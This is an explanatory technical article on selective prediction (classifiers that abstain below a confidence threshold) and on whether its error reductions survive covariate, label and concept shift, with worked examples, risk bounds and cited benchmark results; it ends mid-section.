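# Whether the safety gains of selective prediction persist on live data that shifts

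## What is selective prediction, and what safety does it promise?

Selective prediction is a machine learning technique in which a model answers some inputs and rejects the rest. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, even a blurred scan or a kind of object absent from its training data. A selective classifier also computes a confidence score for each label. If the score is at or above a threshold, it accepts the input and returns the label. Otherwise it rejects the input, and the system passes it to a person or a second system, or falls back on a safe default. The technique is also called "classification with a reject option" or "classification with abstention".

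Selective prediction is attractive where an error does serious harm and an expert is available for the hard cases, as in medical diagnosis. A rejection usually has milder consequences, such as an additional medical test or the transfer of a call from a spoken-dialogue system to a customer representative, both examples from *Learning with Rejection*. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists two benefits besides the lower error rate. Users may trust the system more, and experts save time because only a small number of cases reach them.

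The safety claim rests on this lower error rate, which is measured on held-out data. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such tests assume the data represent the environment where the model will run. That assumption can fail when hospitals buy new scanners or fraudsters change their methods. A selective classifier's advantage in the laboratory is well established, but it is much less certain that the advantage persists on a live stream of changing data.

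### Chow's rule

The field starts with Chow (1957), who studied machines that recognise characters. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. He took the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise as given, so he did not consider what happens when they change.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of $c$ and a right answer has no loss. If the most probable label for an input has probability $p$, then answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, while rejecting has a loss of $c$ whatever the true label. The policy with the lowest expected loss therefore rejects when $1-p > c$, or equivalently when $p < 1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses $c = 0.2$, which makes one error as bad as five rejections. The rule then answers only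 if the probability exceeds 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. (With two classes, $c$ must be below one half for the rule ever to reject, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least one half.) Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives the general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection.

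Nobody knows $p$ in practice. Dalitz observes in *kNN Confidence and Rejection* that an estimate or some other confidence measure has to replace it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

The cost $c$ can be just as hard to determine, for instance when it means weighing a missed tumour against ten minutes of a radiologist's time. Two other formulations don't need $c$. An operator can fix a limit on the error rate and accept as many inputs as the limit allows, or fix the share of inputs to accept and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which orders the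 inputs by expected loss and rejects those above a cutoff, with ties at the cutoff broken at random if needed. The formulations differ only in where they place the cutoff. A confidence score therefore doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it puts the inputs in the right order.

A low score can have two causes, and Chow's rule deals with only one of them. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues uses the term ambiguity rejection for cases where the model abstains because it cannot recover the right relation between input and label, for example because two classes overlap. More training data may not help. In novelty rejection, the model abstains because an input is too unlike anything in the training set. Most neural-network classifiers are discriminative models, which learn the boundary between classes and not what the data as a whole look like. Their confidence supports ambiguity rejection,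 but the survey concludes that it cannot show whether an input departs from the training data. This matters for live use because novel inputs can come from change over time, which the survey lists alongside broken sensors and examples built to deceive the model.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that joins them

In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, a selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The classifier $f$ produces a label. The selection function $g$ equals 1 if the system accepts the input and 0 if it rejects it. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts,

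$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)],$$

and the rejection rate is $1-\phi$. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs,

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi},$$

where the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

For example, a classifier that answers all 10,000 inputs it receives might get 1,000 wrong, an error rate of 10%. If a rejection rule sends the 2,000 inputs with the lowest classifier confidence to reviewers, and those include 800 of the errors, then 200 errors remain among the 8,000 accepted inputs. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2.5%, a quarter of the original error rate.

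The improvement comes entirely from which inputs the rule rejects. If it had rejected 2,000 at random, it would have caught about 200 errors, and the accepted inputs would still contain 800 errors in 8,000, or 10%. A perfect rule would have removed every error with only 1,000 rejections. The actual rule caught 800 errors, but the model had the other 1,200 rejected inputs right, so the reviewers spent most of their time on cases that needed no review. If we follow Chow and count each error as 1 and each review as $c$, the total loss is 1,000 for answering everything and $200 + 2{,}000c$ for the selective system. Rejection therefore reduces the total loss as long as $c$ is less than 0.4.

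Selective risk leaves out errors on the rejected inputs. The whole system makes 200 errors in 10,000 if the reviewers make no mistakes, and 400 if they get a tenth of their 2,000 cases wrong. The 200 errors on accepted inputs are silent errors, meaning wrong predictions with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so no reviewer looks at them.

Moving the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk. Plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve, which can be used to compare confidence scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One was the highest class probability in the network's output. The other came from running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varied. The two scores ranked the photographs differently, so at 60% coverage the error rate was 10% with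 the highest class probability and more than 20% with the variation score.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. A low AURC can come from a good ordering or from an accurate classifier, so researchers often subtract the AURC of an ideal ordering, which places every correct prediction before every error. The difference is called the excess AURC. In the example above, the ideal curve stays at zero up to 90% coverage, then rises to 10% at full coverage.

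### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold may have given 2.5% on one labelled sample partly by luck. Two procedures use the sample to calculate a limit that holds with a stated probability.

Geifman and El-Yaniv call their algorithm Selection with Guaranteed Risk. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a set of $m$ labelled examples, a target error rate $r^*$ and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. The algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each step it counts the errors among the examples above the current threshold and computes an upper bound on the true selective risk. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold; otherwise it tries a higher one.

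The bound comes from the binomial distribution. With $e$ errors among $n$ accepted examples, it is the value $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The bound $b$ is the error rate at which the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer is $\delta$. With no errors in 100 accepted cases and $\delta = 0.1$, the sum reduces to $(1-b)^{100} = 0.1$, which gives $b \approx 0.023$, a 90% upper bound of about 2.3%. Getting the bound under 1% takes 230 accepted cases without an error. In the base example, where the model was wrong on 200 of 8,000 accepted inputs, the 90% bound is about 2.7%.

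These figures hold only if the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. The algorithm tries several thresholds and may pick one that did well by chance, so it divides $\delta$ by the number of search steps, $\log_2 m$ rounded up. If the 100 clean cases were the accepted part of 125 labelled ones, the search takes seven steps, each uses $\delta = 0.1/7$, and the bound rises from 2.3% to about 4.2%.

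The procedure worked as intended on image benchmarks. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a target of 1%, a network with an overall error of about 6.5% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) kept 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The share of images a network can keep while meeting a target depends heavily on the task. With a 2% target, coverage was 85% on CIFAR-10 but only 21% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and where the same type of network made far more errors. The bound remains valid even if the confidence score is poor, though it can then be far from the target.

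*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, it uses labelled data to test the hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds the limit $\alpha$. For selective classification, the p-value is the same binomial tail as above. With no errors in 100 cases and a limit of 2.5%, the p-value is $0.975^{100} \approx 0.08$, low enough to reject the hypothesis at $\delta = 0.1$. With a limit of 2%, it is $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, which is too high. The user may choose any threshold whose hypothesis is rejected, provided that the procedure keeps the chance of even one false rejection below $\delta$.

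The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds. With the 1,001 thresholds that Angelopoulos and colleagues used on ImageNet, a 2.5% limit would require 364 accepted cases without an error, compared with 91 for a single threshold. Fixed sequence testing avoids this correction by starting from the strictest threshold, loosening it step by step, and stopping at the first one that fails the test. The method also does not assume that selective risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. This is useful because, with an imperfect score, a stricter threshold can discard correct predictions and raise the error rate among those that remain.

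Both papers assume that the labelled examples are independent draws from one distribution, and they bound the risk under that same distribution. Exchangeability matters when the bound is applied to new inputs. It is the slightly weaker assumption that one could swap calibration data and new data without changing their joint distribution, and independent draws from a single distribution always satisfy it. Conformal prediction, a related method that uses held-out labelled data to produce sets of labels with a stated error rate, needs only exchangeability. An analyst could test the assumption by shuffling last month's calibration cases together with this month's inputs and trying to tell which month each came from. If the analyst can do better than guessing, the assumption is false, and the 2.3% applies only to last month.

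### Calibration is a different property from ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often predictions are correct. For example, 70% of predictions with a score of 0.7 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Ranking quality is how well the score places errors below correct predictions. The usual measure is failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a lower score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Random ranking gives a failure AUROC of 0.5.

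A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for rejection. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) note in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that an estimator that returns the average outcome for every input is calibrated but not necessarily accurate. In the base example, assigning a confidence of 0.9 to each of the 10,000 predictions gives perfect calibration, because 90% of them are correct. But every threshold then accepts either all of the inputs or none, and the failure AUROC is 0.5.

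A score can also order the inputs well without being calibrated. Squaring a calibrated score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.7 into 0.49, which destroys the calibration but keeps the order. If the operator also moves the threshold from 0.7 to 0.49, the system accepts exactly the same inputs as before. The same is true of any monotone rescaling, with the threshold rescaled to match. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis (Rabanser, 2025), divides the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one into five sources of error, including faulty ranking, and argues that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

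Calibration still matters. An operator who applies Chow's rule with a fixed threshold of 0.8 relies on predictions scored 0.8 being right about 80% of the time, and rescaling the scores without moving the threshold changes how many inputs the system rejects. Some users also need the probability itself. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is most likely right, so a selective classifier may well accept it, but knowing that the risk is 30% could change the patient's care.

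### Kinds of shift

The phrase "the data have changed" covers several events that affect a selective classifier differently.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a plant-identification app trained only on summer photographs might start to receive pictures of bare winter branches. A botanist would label each picture just as before, but the app has seen hardly any pictures like these.

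Under label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, when influenza season begins, a larger share of people with a fever have influenza, but the illness causes the same symptoms as before.

Concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input. For example, after a company stops reimbursing business-class fares, its expense classifier should reject a receipt identical to one it correctly approved the month before.

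Real changes often combine these kinds of shift. A hospital that opens a clinic for older patients gets scans that look different and a higher rate of disease at the same time. Drift is any such shift that unfolds over time in a data stream, either gradually, like the build-up of an influenza season, or overnight, like the new travel policy. The size of a change in the inputs is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. Fisch and colleagues note that a shift in input features is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting what happens to accuracy. The expense classifier's inputs do not change at all, yet its answers become wrong. A photo archive that receives many more pictures of one easily recognised breed of dog has different inputs, but its classifier need not become less accurate.

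Delayed labels make all of this harder to see. A lender learns whether a loan was sound only after months of repayments. In the lung-cancer task of Fisch and colleagues, the label is whether the patient develops cancer within six years of the scan, so a negative label takes six years to confirm. Selective prediction adds to the problem because reviewers label the inputs that the system rejects, while the accepted inputs, which contain the silent errors, may be labeled late or never.

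### Three meanings of "the gain persists"

The claim that selective prediction still works after a shift may mean that, on the new data, the classifier's selective risk is lower than its error rate would be with no rejections. Both numbers may be much worse than they were before the shift.

Another meaning is that the promised error limit still holds. Selection with Guaranteed Risk and *Learn then Test* offer safety in this sense, which is probably the one a regulator or hospital would have in mind.

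The claim may also be that the rejection rate stays within what reviewers can handle. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies cases where the penalty for a rejection can't be set precisely and the bottleneck is how fast people can process rejected inputs. Chow's 1957 paper had already treated both this version of the problem and the one with a fixed penalty for each rejection.

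These can hold or fail separately. Suppose the operator in the base example has promised at most 3% errors among accepted inputs, and the reviewers can handle 2,500 cases in every 10,000. The three altered streams below are invented and use round numbers.

| Stream of 10,000 inputs | Errors if the model answers all | Rejected inputs (errors among them) | Selective risk | Beats answering everything | Within the 3% limit | Within 2,500 reviews |
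|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (800) | 2.5% | yes | yes | yes |
| Harder inputs, same rejection rate | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (1,200) | 10% | yes | no | yes |
| Harder inputs, many more rejections | 2,000 (20%) | 5,000 (1,900) | 2% | yes | yes | no |
| Easier inputs, score no better than chance | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (40) | 2% | no | yes | yes |

With harder inputs at the same rejection rate, rejection halves the error rate. A study that compared only selective and full error would count this as a success, even though the accepted answers are wrong more than three times as often as the operator promised. With many more rejections, the error rate stays within the limit, but half the stream needs a reviewer and there are only enough reviewers for a quarter of it. Easier inputs meet the operator's requirements, but the rejection rule contributes nothing, and the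 error rate stays within the limit only because the inputs happen to be easy.

The three also differ in how soon an operator can check them. The operator can count rejections the same day, without labels. Checking the error limit requires labels for a sample of accepted inputs. Comparing the system with one that answers everything also requires labels for rejected inputs and a record of what the model would have answered.

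## How can a change in the data remove the gain?

Rejecting inputs lowers the error rate only if the model is wrong more often on those inputs than on the ones it accepts. After the data changes, the model may make more errors on all kinds of inputs. Its confidence may also rise or fall while the threshold stays fixed, or the confidence score may stop ranking errors below correct predictions. The base example shows how the effects of these changes differ.

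### Twice as many errors, three outcomes

Suppose the stream drifts until the classifier gets 2,000 of 10,000 inputs wrong instead of 1,000. The operator leaves the threshold alone.

| Case | Errors if the model answers all | Rejected inputs (errors among them) | Silent errors | Selective risk | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (800) | 200 of 8,000 | 2.5% | fourfold |
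| Ranking holds | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (1,600) | 400 of 8,000 | 5% | fourfold |
| Scores rise | 2,000 (20%) | 1,000 (500) | 1,500 of 9,000 | 16.7% | 1.2-fold |
| Ranking lost | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (400) | 1,600 of 8,000 | 20% | none |

If the ranking holds, the rule still catches four in five errors, and rejection still cuts the error rate to a quarter. But the operator's error rate is now twice the promised 2.5%. By Chow's accounting, rejection has become more worthwhile because most reviews now catch a mistake. It reduces the total loss as long as a review causes less than 0.8 times the loss of an error, up from 0.4 before the change.

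(Strictly, this case needs a slightly better score than before. If errors and correct predictions each kept their old distribution of scores, the threshold would reject 1,600 errors and about 1,067 correct predictions. That means 2,667 reviews and a selective risk of 5.5%.)

If scores rise, only 1,000 inputs fall below the threshold, and 1,500 errors get through. The operator sees the reviewers' workload halve, as it would if the inputs had become easier. Raising the threshold until the system rejects 2,000 inputs again would help, but how much depends on how the scores rank the inputs. In the best case, all 1,000 additional rejections are errors, which leaves 500 errors among 8,000 answers, or 6.25%.

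If the confidence ranking becomes no better than random, the 2,000 rejected inputs contain 400 errors, as a random sample would. Coverage is still 80%, so the rejection count looks normal. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because accepting only half the inputs would still leave a 20% error rate. How much the ranking degrades over months of real drift has to be measured, but nothing in the design of a selective classifier prevents it from degrading.

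### A limit on the damage under covariate shift

Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but not the chance that the model gets that input wrong. If there is a limit on how much the frequencies can change, old labels are therefore enough to bound the selective risk on the new data.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study selective prediction under such a limit. Their central quantity is the density ratio $w(x)$, which is how many times as likely input $x$ is in the new stream as in the old one. A simple bound follows from their set-up. Let $\rho(x)$ be the chance that the model is wrong on $x$, and let $g$ be the selection function, as before. The new selective risk is then

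$$R_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\rho(X)\,g(X)]}{\phi_{\text{new}}}.$$

An average over the new stream equals an average over the old stream in which each input has weight $w(x)$. If no accepted input becomes more than $W$ times as likely, replacing each weight by $W$ can only increase the total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\rho\,g] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,\rho\,g] \le W\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\rho\,g].$$

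Writing $J$ for the old joint rate of "accepted and wrong", $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\rho\,g]$, gives

$$R_{\text{new}} \le \frac{W J}{\phi_{\text{new}}}.$$

In the base example, 200 of 10,000 inputs were accepted and wrong, so $J = 0.02$. If $W = 3$ and coverage falls to 0.6, the bound is $3 \times 0.02 / 0.6 = 10\%$, four times the old selective risk.

A stream can reach this figure. Suppose the inputs behind the silent errors triple, from 2% of the stream to 6%, while the accepted inputs that the model gets right shrink from 78% to 54% and the rejected ones grow from 20% to 40%. The system then answers 60% of the stream and gets 10% of those answers wrong, although the model is no worse on any single input. If the shift had instead scaled all accepted inputs equally, selective risk would have stayed at 2.5%. The damage depends on whether the shift makes the model's confident mistakes a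 larger share of the accepted inputs, which the operator cannot see without labels.

The bound divides by the new coverage, so it loosens when coverage falls, even though a system that rejects more looks more cautious. If the system accepts only a tenth of the new stream, the same $W$ allows a selective risk of 60%, so the small accepted set may consist mostly of the old silent errors. Rejected inputs may become more common by any factor, since they affect the bound only through coverage.

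The bound is also useful only for small shifts. To guarantee a selective risk of 3% with coverage still at 80%, it requires $W \le 1.2$, so no accepted input may become more than 20% more likely. Ordinary changes in a stream easily exceed that. If pictures of bare winter branches made up 1% of a plant app's old data and make up 30% of its traffic in January, their frequency has risen thirtyfold. If the app accepts them, the bound with $J = 0.02$ and 60% coverage is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

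An operator can estimate $J$ from old labelled data and count the new coverage directly, but needs another source for $W$. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an operator who knows only a cap on the density ratio can estimate coverage without labels, but not selective risk. They also prove a stronger result about certifying both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage. For some such targets, no valid procedure given only the cap can reliably certify every stream that meets them, however much old labelled and new unlabelled data it has.

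Knowing the ratio itself would be better, because the operator could then reweight the old labelled examples instead of assuming the worst. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is bounded or exactly known. In practice the operator must estimate it, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites earlier findings that corrections based on estimated ratios can have high variance even under seemingly minor shifts.

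The same argument covers label shift if no pair of input and label becomes more than $W$ times as frequent. If influenza rises from 5% to 15% of fever cases and the symptoms of each illness stay the same, each influenza case becomes three times as likely and every other case slightly less likely, so $W = 3$.

### Inputs from where there was no data

The bound fails when new inputs lie where the old distribution had no probability, because the density ratio there would have a zero denominator and no finite $W$ exists. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) rules out this case in its result on shifted data by assuming that the test distribution puts no probability where the training distribution has none.

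Behind the division by zero is a plain lack of evidence. Suppose a hospital installs a scanner whose images resemble nothing in the old data, and the system accepts 500 of them in every 10,000 inputs. The model may be right on all 500 or wrong on all 500, and both possibilities fit every old label equally well. If $\nu$ is the share of the new stream that is accepted and has no counterpart in the old data, the most one can claim is

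$$R_{\text{new}} \le \frac{W J + \nu}{\phi_{\text{new}}}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$ and the other numbers as before, the bound rises from 10% to 18.3%. Rejecting the unfamiliar images would bring $\nu$ back down, but the usual confidence score is poorly suited to this. Hendrickx and colleagues concluded in their survey that it does not show whether an input departs from the training data. It's also hard to say where the old data end. No two scans are identical, so deciding whether a new one has a counterpart among the old ones requires judgement about which differences matter.

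### When the labels change and the inputs do not

If employees keep submitting the same receipts in the same proportions after the company in the earlier example stops reimbursing business-class fares, the change is a pure concept shift. The classifier computes its label and confidence from the receipt alone, so it gives each receipt the same label and confidence as before. Coverage and the distribution of confidence scores therefore stay the same.

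Suppose 300 of every 10,000 receipts are for business class, and the classifier used to approve all of them correctly and with high confidence. After the policy change, all 300 approvals are wrong, and none of these receipts reaches a reviewer. Silent errors rise from 200 to 500 among the 8,000 accepted receipts, so selective risk rises from 2.5% to 6.25%.

A more sophisticated rejection rule would not help if it also used only the inputs. The receipts have the same distribution before and after the policy change, so any procedure that uses only them, with or without the model's outputs, to decide what to reject or when to raise an alarm will make each possible decision with the same probability in both periods. For example, a drift alarm that goes off in 5% of ordinary weeks will also go off in 5% of the weeks after the change. This holds however complex the procedure is and however much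 unlabelled data it has. Only new labels or other outside information, such as the text of the new policy, can distinguish the two periods.

The density-ratio bound fails for the same reason. The pair "business-class receipt, reject" had probability zero before the policy change and has positive probability after it, so no finite $W$ bounds the ratio.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the inputs change along with the correct answers. Employees who hear of the new policy will probably buy fewer business-class tickets, which will change the mix of receipts. A monitor on the inputs might detect that change, but the size of the change need not be related to the number of new errors.

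### Measuring the distance from an ideal selective classifier

The three drift cases had to specify how many errors the rule caught. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, try to explain where such numbers come from. Their benchmark is the ideal ordering described earlier. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage $\phi$ is

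$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,\phi) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi \le a,\\ a/\phi & \text{if } \phi > a.\end{cases}$$

The selective classification gap $\Delta(\phi)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the real accuracy on accepted inputs. Integrating the gap over all coverage levels gives the excess AURC.

At 80% coverage, the base example has an ideal accuracy of 100% and a real accuracy of 97.5%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The gap grows to 5 points if ranking holds after the drift and to 20 if ranking is lost. However, the gap can be small even when selective risk is far above the promised level. In the case where scores rise, the gap is only 5.6 points, although selective risk is 16.7%. The system accepts 9,000 inputs but the model gets only 8,000 right in total, so even the ideal ordering would have to accept 1,000 errors, which the gap doesn't count.

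Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of terms:

$$\Delta(\phi) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}(\phi) + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}}(\phi) + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(\phi).$$

The Bayes term is the error rate that the best possible classifier would still have on the accepted inputs. If 70% of scans that look a certain way show a tumour and 30% do not, any classifier gets at least 30% of them wrong. A drift towards blurrier scans can increase this error rate.

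The approximation term is how far the actual model falls short of that best classifier on the accepted inputs. A small network may be unable to represent the right boundary between classes, and a larger one can reduce the term.

The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It equals the model's accuracy on the share $\phi$ of inputs it is most likely to get right, minus its accuracy on the inputs it accepts. The term is zero if the confidence score selects the inputs the model is most likely to get right.

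Measuring the gap on real test data adds two more terms. The statistical term shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The residual term covers everything else, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift. It also includes the noise from choosing a threshold on a finite sample. With 1,000 examples and a target coverage of 80%, actual coverage typically misses the target by a little over one percentage point.

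The sum is a useful list of possible causes, but it doesn't divide the gap among them. Suppose every input in the base example has one definite label, so the Bayes term is zero. The best classifier would make no errors on the 8,000 accepted inputs, so the approximation term is 2.5 points. An ideal choice of 8,000 inputs would also contain no errors, so the ranking term is 2.5 points too. The terms add up to 5 points, although the gap is only 2.5, because both count the same 200 errors. In general, the Bayes and approximation terms alone add up to the selective risk, which the gap can never exceed. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their terms can interact, which makes it hard to attribute a gap to a single cause.

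They treat shift even more loosely. They bound its contribution by a distance between the training and test distributions, namely the largest difference in average value that any function from a given class shows between the two. They conclude that larger shifts lead to wider gaps, but an upper bound shows only that the gap could be wider. The photo archive's influx of dog pictures, for instance, is a large shift that need not do any harm. And if the functions in the class depend only on the input, the distance is zero under pure concept shift, even though that kind of shift more than doubled the expense classifier's silent errors. A separate shift term is needed only when the other terms describe the old data. If the Bayes, approximation and ranking terms were calculated on the new stream, they would already include the shift's effects.

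### Why recalibration barely helps

Recalibrating misleading confidence scores without changing their order leaves the gap unchanged and can do no more than moving the threshold. It could raise the rejection rate again where scores have risen, but it could not help where the ranking is lost.

The most common method, temperature scaling, can change the order of the inputs, but only when there are three or more classes. It divides the network's raw score for each class by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the scores are converted into probabilities. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has raw scores of $-2, -3, -3$ and another has $0, -0.1, -3$. At $T = 1$ their highest class probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system would accept the first input before the second. At $T = 3$ the probabilities are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. The higher temperature raises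 the probabilities of classes that were well behind, and the first input has two such classes.

They argue that such swaps are rare because the two probabilities are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a pair that has swapped stays swapped as the temperature moves further, until the two probabilities are equal again. The measurements are more convincing. On CIFAR-100, they compared the plain highest class probability with temperature scaling and with two methods that can reorder inputs more freely. Self-adaptive training adjusts the labels of uncertain examples while the network learns, and a deep ensemble averages the predictions of five networks trained from different random starts. Rabanser's thesis has the full results for a small convolutional network and two larger ones.

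| Method | Small network: gap area / ECE | ResNet-18: gap area / ECE | WideResNet-50: gap area / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

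Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but barely changed the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter. Using the larger ResNet-18 instead of the small network reduced it far more than either, which is consistent with the decomposition, in which the model itself is an important factor. These results are from unshifted images, so they don't show that an ensemble would keep its advantage after a shift.

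### The gap on shifted data

Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of shift on three kinds of data, using the highest class probability as the score and averaging over five random seeds. Their synthetic set, two moons, consists of points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained on the original crescents, then either sheared the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees, or translated them 1 unit to the right and half a unit down. The gap area after the translation was 0.116.

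They describe these changes as covariate shifts, which is not entirely right. Each point keeps its label when it moves, so it can land where points of the other class used to lie. The correct label for that location has then changed, but the model's only input is the location. Part of the damage on the two moons data may therefore come from concept shift, which the model's confidence can't detect.

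CIFAR-10C is a cleaner test because its changes to the images leave the correct labels the same. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five levels of severity. When the experiment pooled all 15 kinds at each severity, the gap area grew more than twentyfold, from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity. On Camelyon17, a cancer-detection task with tissue images, the model's curve also fell further below the ideal when the model was tested on images from a different hospital system.

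The paper's reading is that abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs". The gap area can't establish this by itself, because it also grows when the model merely makes more errors. For a score that orders inputs at random, accuracy is $a$ at every coverage, and the area works out as

$$\int_0^1 \big(\overline{\text{acc}}(a,\phi) - a\big)\,d\phi = a \ln\frac{1}{a}.$$

For a random ordering, this area is 0.095 when the model is right 90% of the time and 0.179 when it is right 80% of the time, though the ordering is equally useless in both cases. A random ordering would produce the 0.106 seen on the worst corruptions if accuracy were about 89%, and a larger area at any lower accuracy down to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The model's accuracy on those corruptions was very probably below 89%, so ordering the images by its confidence was still better than ordering them at random,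 although the gain had shrunk relative to the ideal.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) supports this more moderate reading. It measured a normalised form of AURC for ImageNet classifiers under shift, after tuning their confidence scores. The drop in the classifiers' own accuracy explained the decline in selective performance, so the result is closer to the case where ranking holds than to the one where it is lost.

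A change in the mix of inputs can come closer to removing the gain. In a small experiment, Rabanser and Papernot gave the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google language model, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They ranked the questions by how well humans and language models agreed on them. The gap area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random ordering has an area of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest quarter the model's confidence ordered its answers at best slightly better than chance. Choosing the questions this way exaggerates the contrast, since those on which models and humans disagree are likely to include many that this model gets wrong. Still, a service whose users moved from the easy questions to the noisy ones would lose most of its benefit from rejection, even with the same model and the same score.

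All of these areas come from curves drawn by setting a new threshold on the shifted data for each coverage level, but a live system keeps its old threshold. In the case where scores rise, a curve drawn after the drift could show a selective risk as low as 6.25% at 80% coverage, while the live system accepts 90% of its inputs and is wrong on 16.7% of those.

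## Does calibrated confidence stay reliable outside the training distribution?

A live system that keeps its old threshold relies on its confidence scores staying calibrated. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.95 to limit errors to 5%, predictions with 95% confidence must still be right 95% of the time on next month's data. Good calibration on held-out data doesn't ensure this. Confidence usually becomes less reliable as the data shifts further, and most often it becomes too high.

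### What lost calibration does to a threshold

Suppose a classifier uses only four confidence levels and is perfectly calibrated on the old data. After a shift, it assigns each level to as many inputs as before but is right less often at every level.

| Stated confidence | Inputs | Right before the shift (errors) | Right after the shift (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4,000 | 99% (40) | 94% (240) |
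| 95% | 4,000 | 95% (200) | 80% (800) |
| 80% | 1,000 | 80% (200) | 60% (400) |
| 60% | 1,000 | 60% (400) | 45% (550) |

An operator sets the confidence threshold at 0.95 so that every accepted answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Before the shift, the system accepts 8,000 inputs and gets 240 of them wrong, or 3%. After the shift, it still accepts 8,000 but gets 1,040 wrong, or 13%. Reviewers receive 2,000 cases in both periods, so the operator can't detect the rise in errors from their workload.

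Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts coverage to 40% and still leaves a 6% error rate among the answered inputs, so no threshold meets the 5% limit. Under Chow's rule with a loss of 0.05 per review, answering the 4,000 inputs at 95% confidence now gives a total loss of 800, compared with 200 for reviewing them all. If the scores were calibrated to the new data, the four confidence levels would be 94%, 80%, 60% and 45%, and the old threshold would reject every input. This would be the correct decision under the 5% limit, though it would overwhelm the reviewers.

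The confidence levels still rank the inputs correctly, and rejection still lowers the error rate from 19.9% to 13%.

### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Most neural classifiers compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probabilities cover only the classes in the training data, so they leave no room for "none of these". With two classes whose raw scores differ by $z$, the confidence in the higher-scoring class is

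$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

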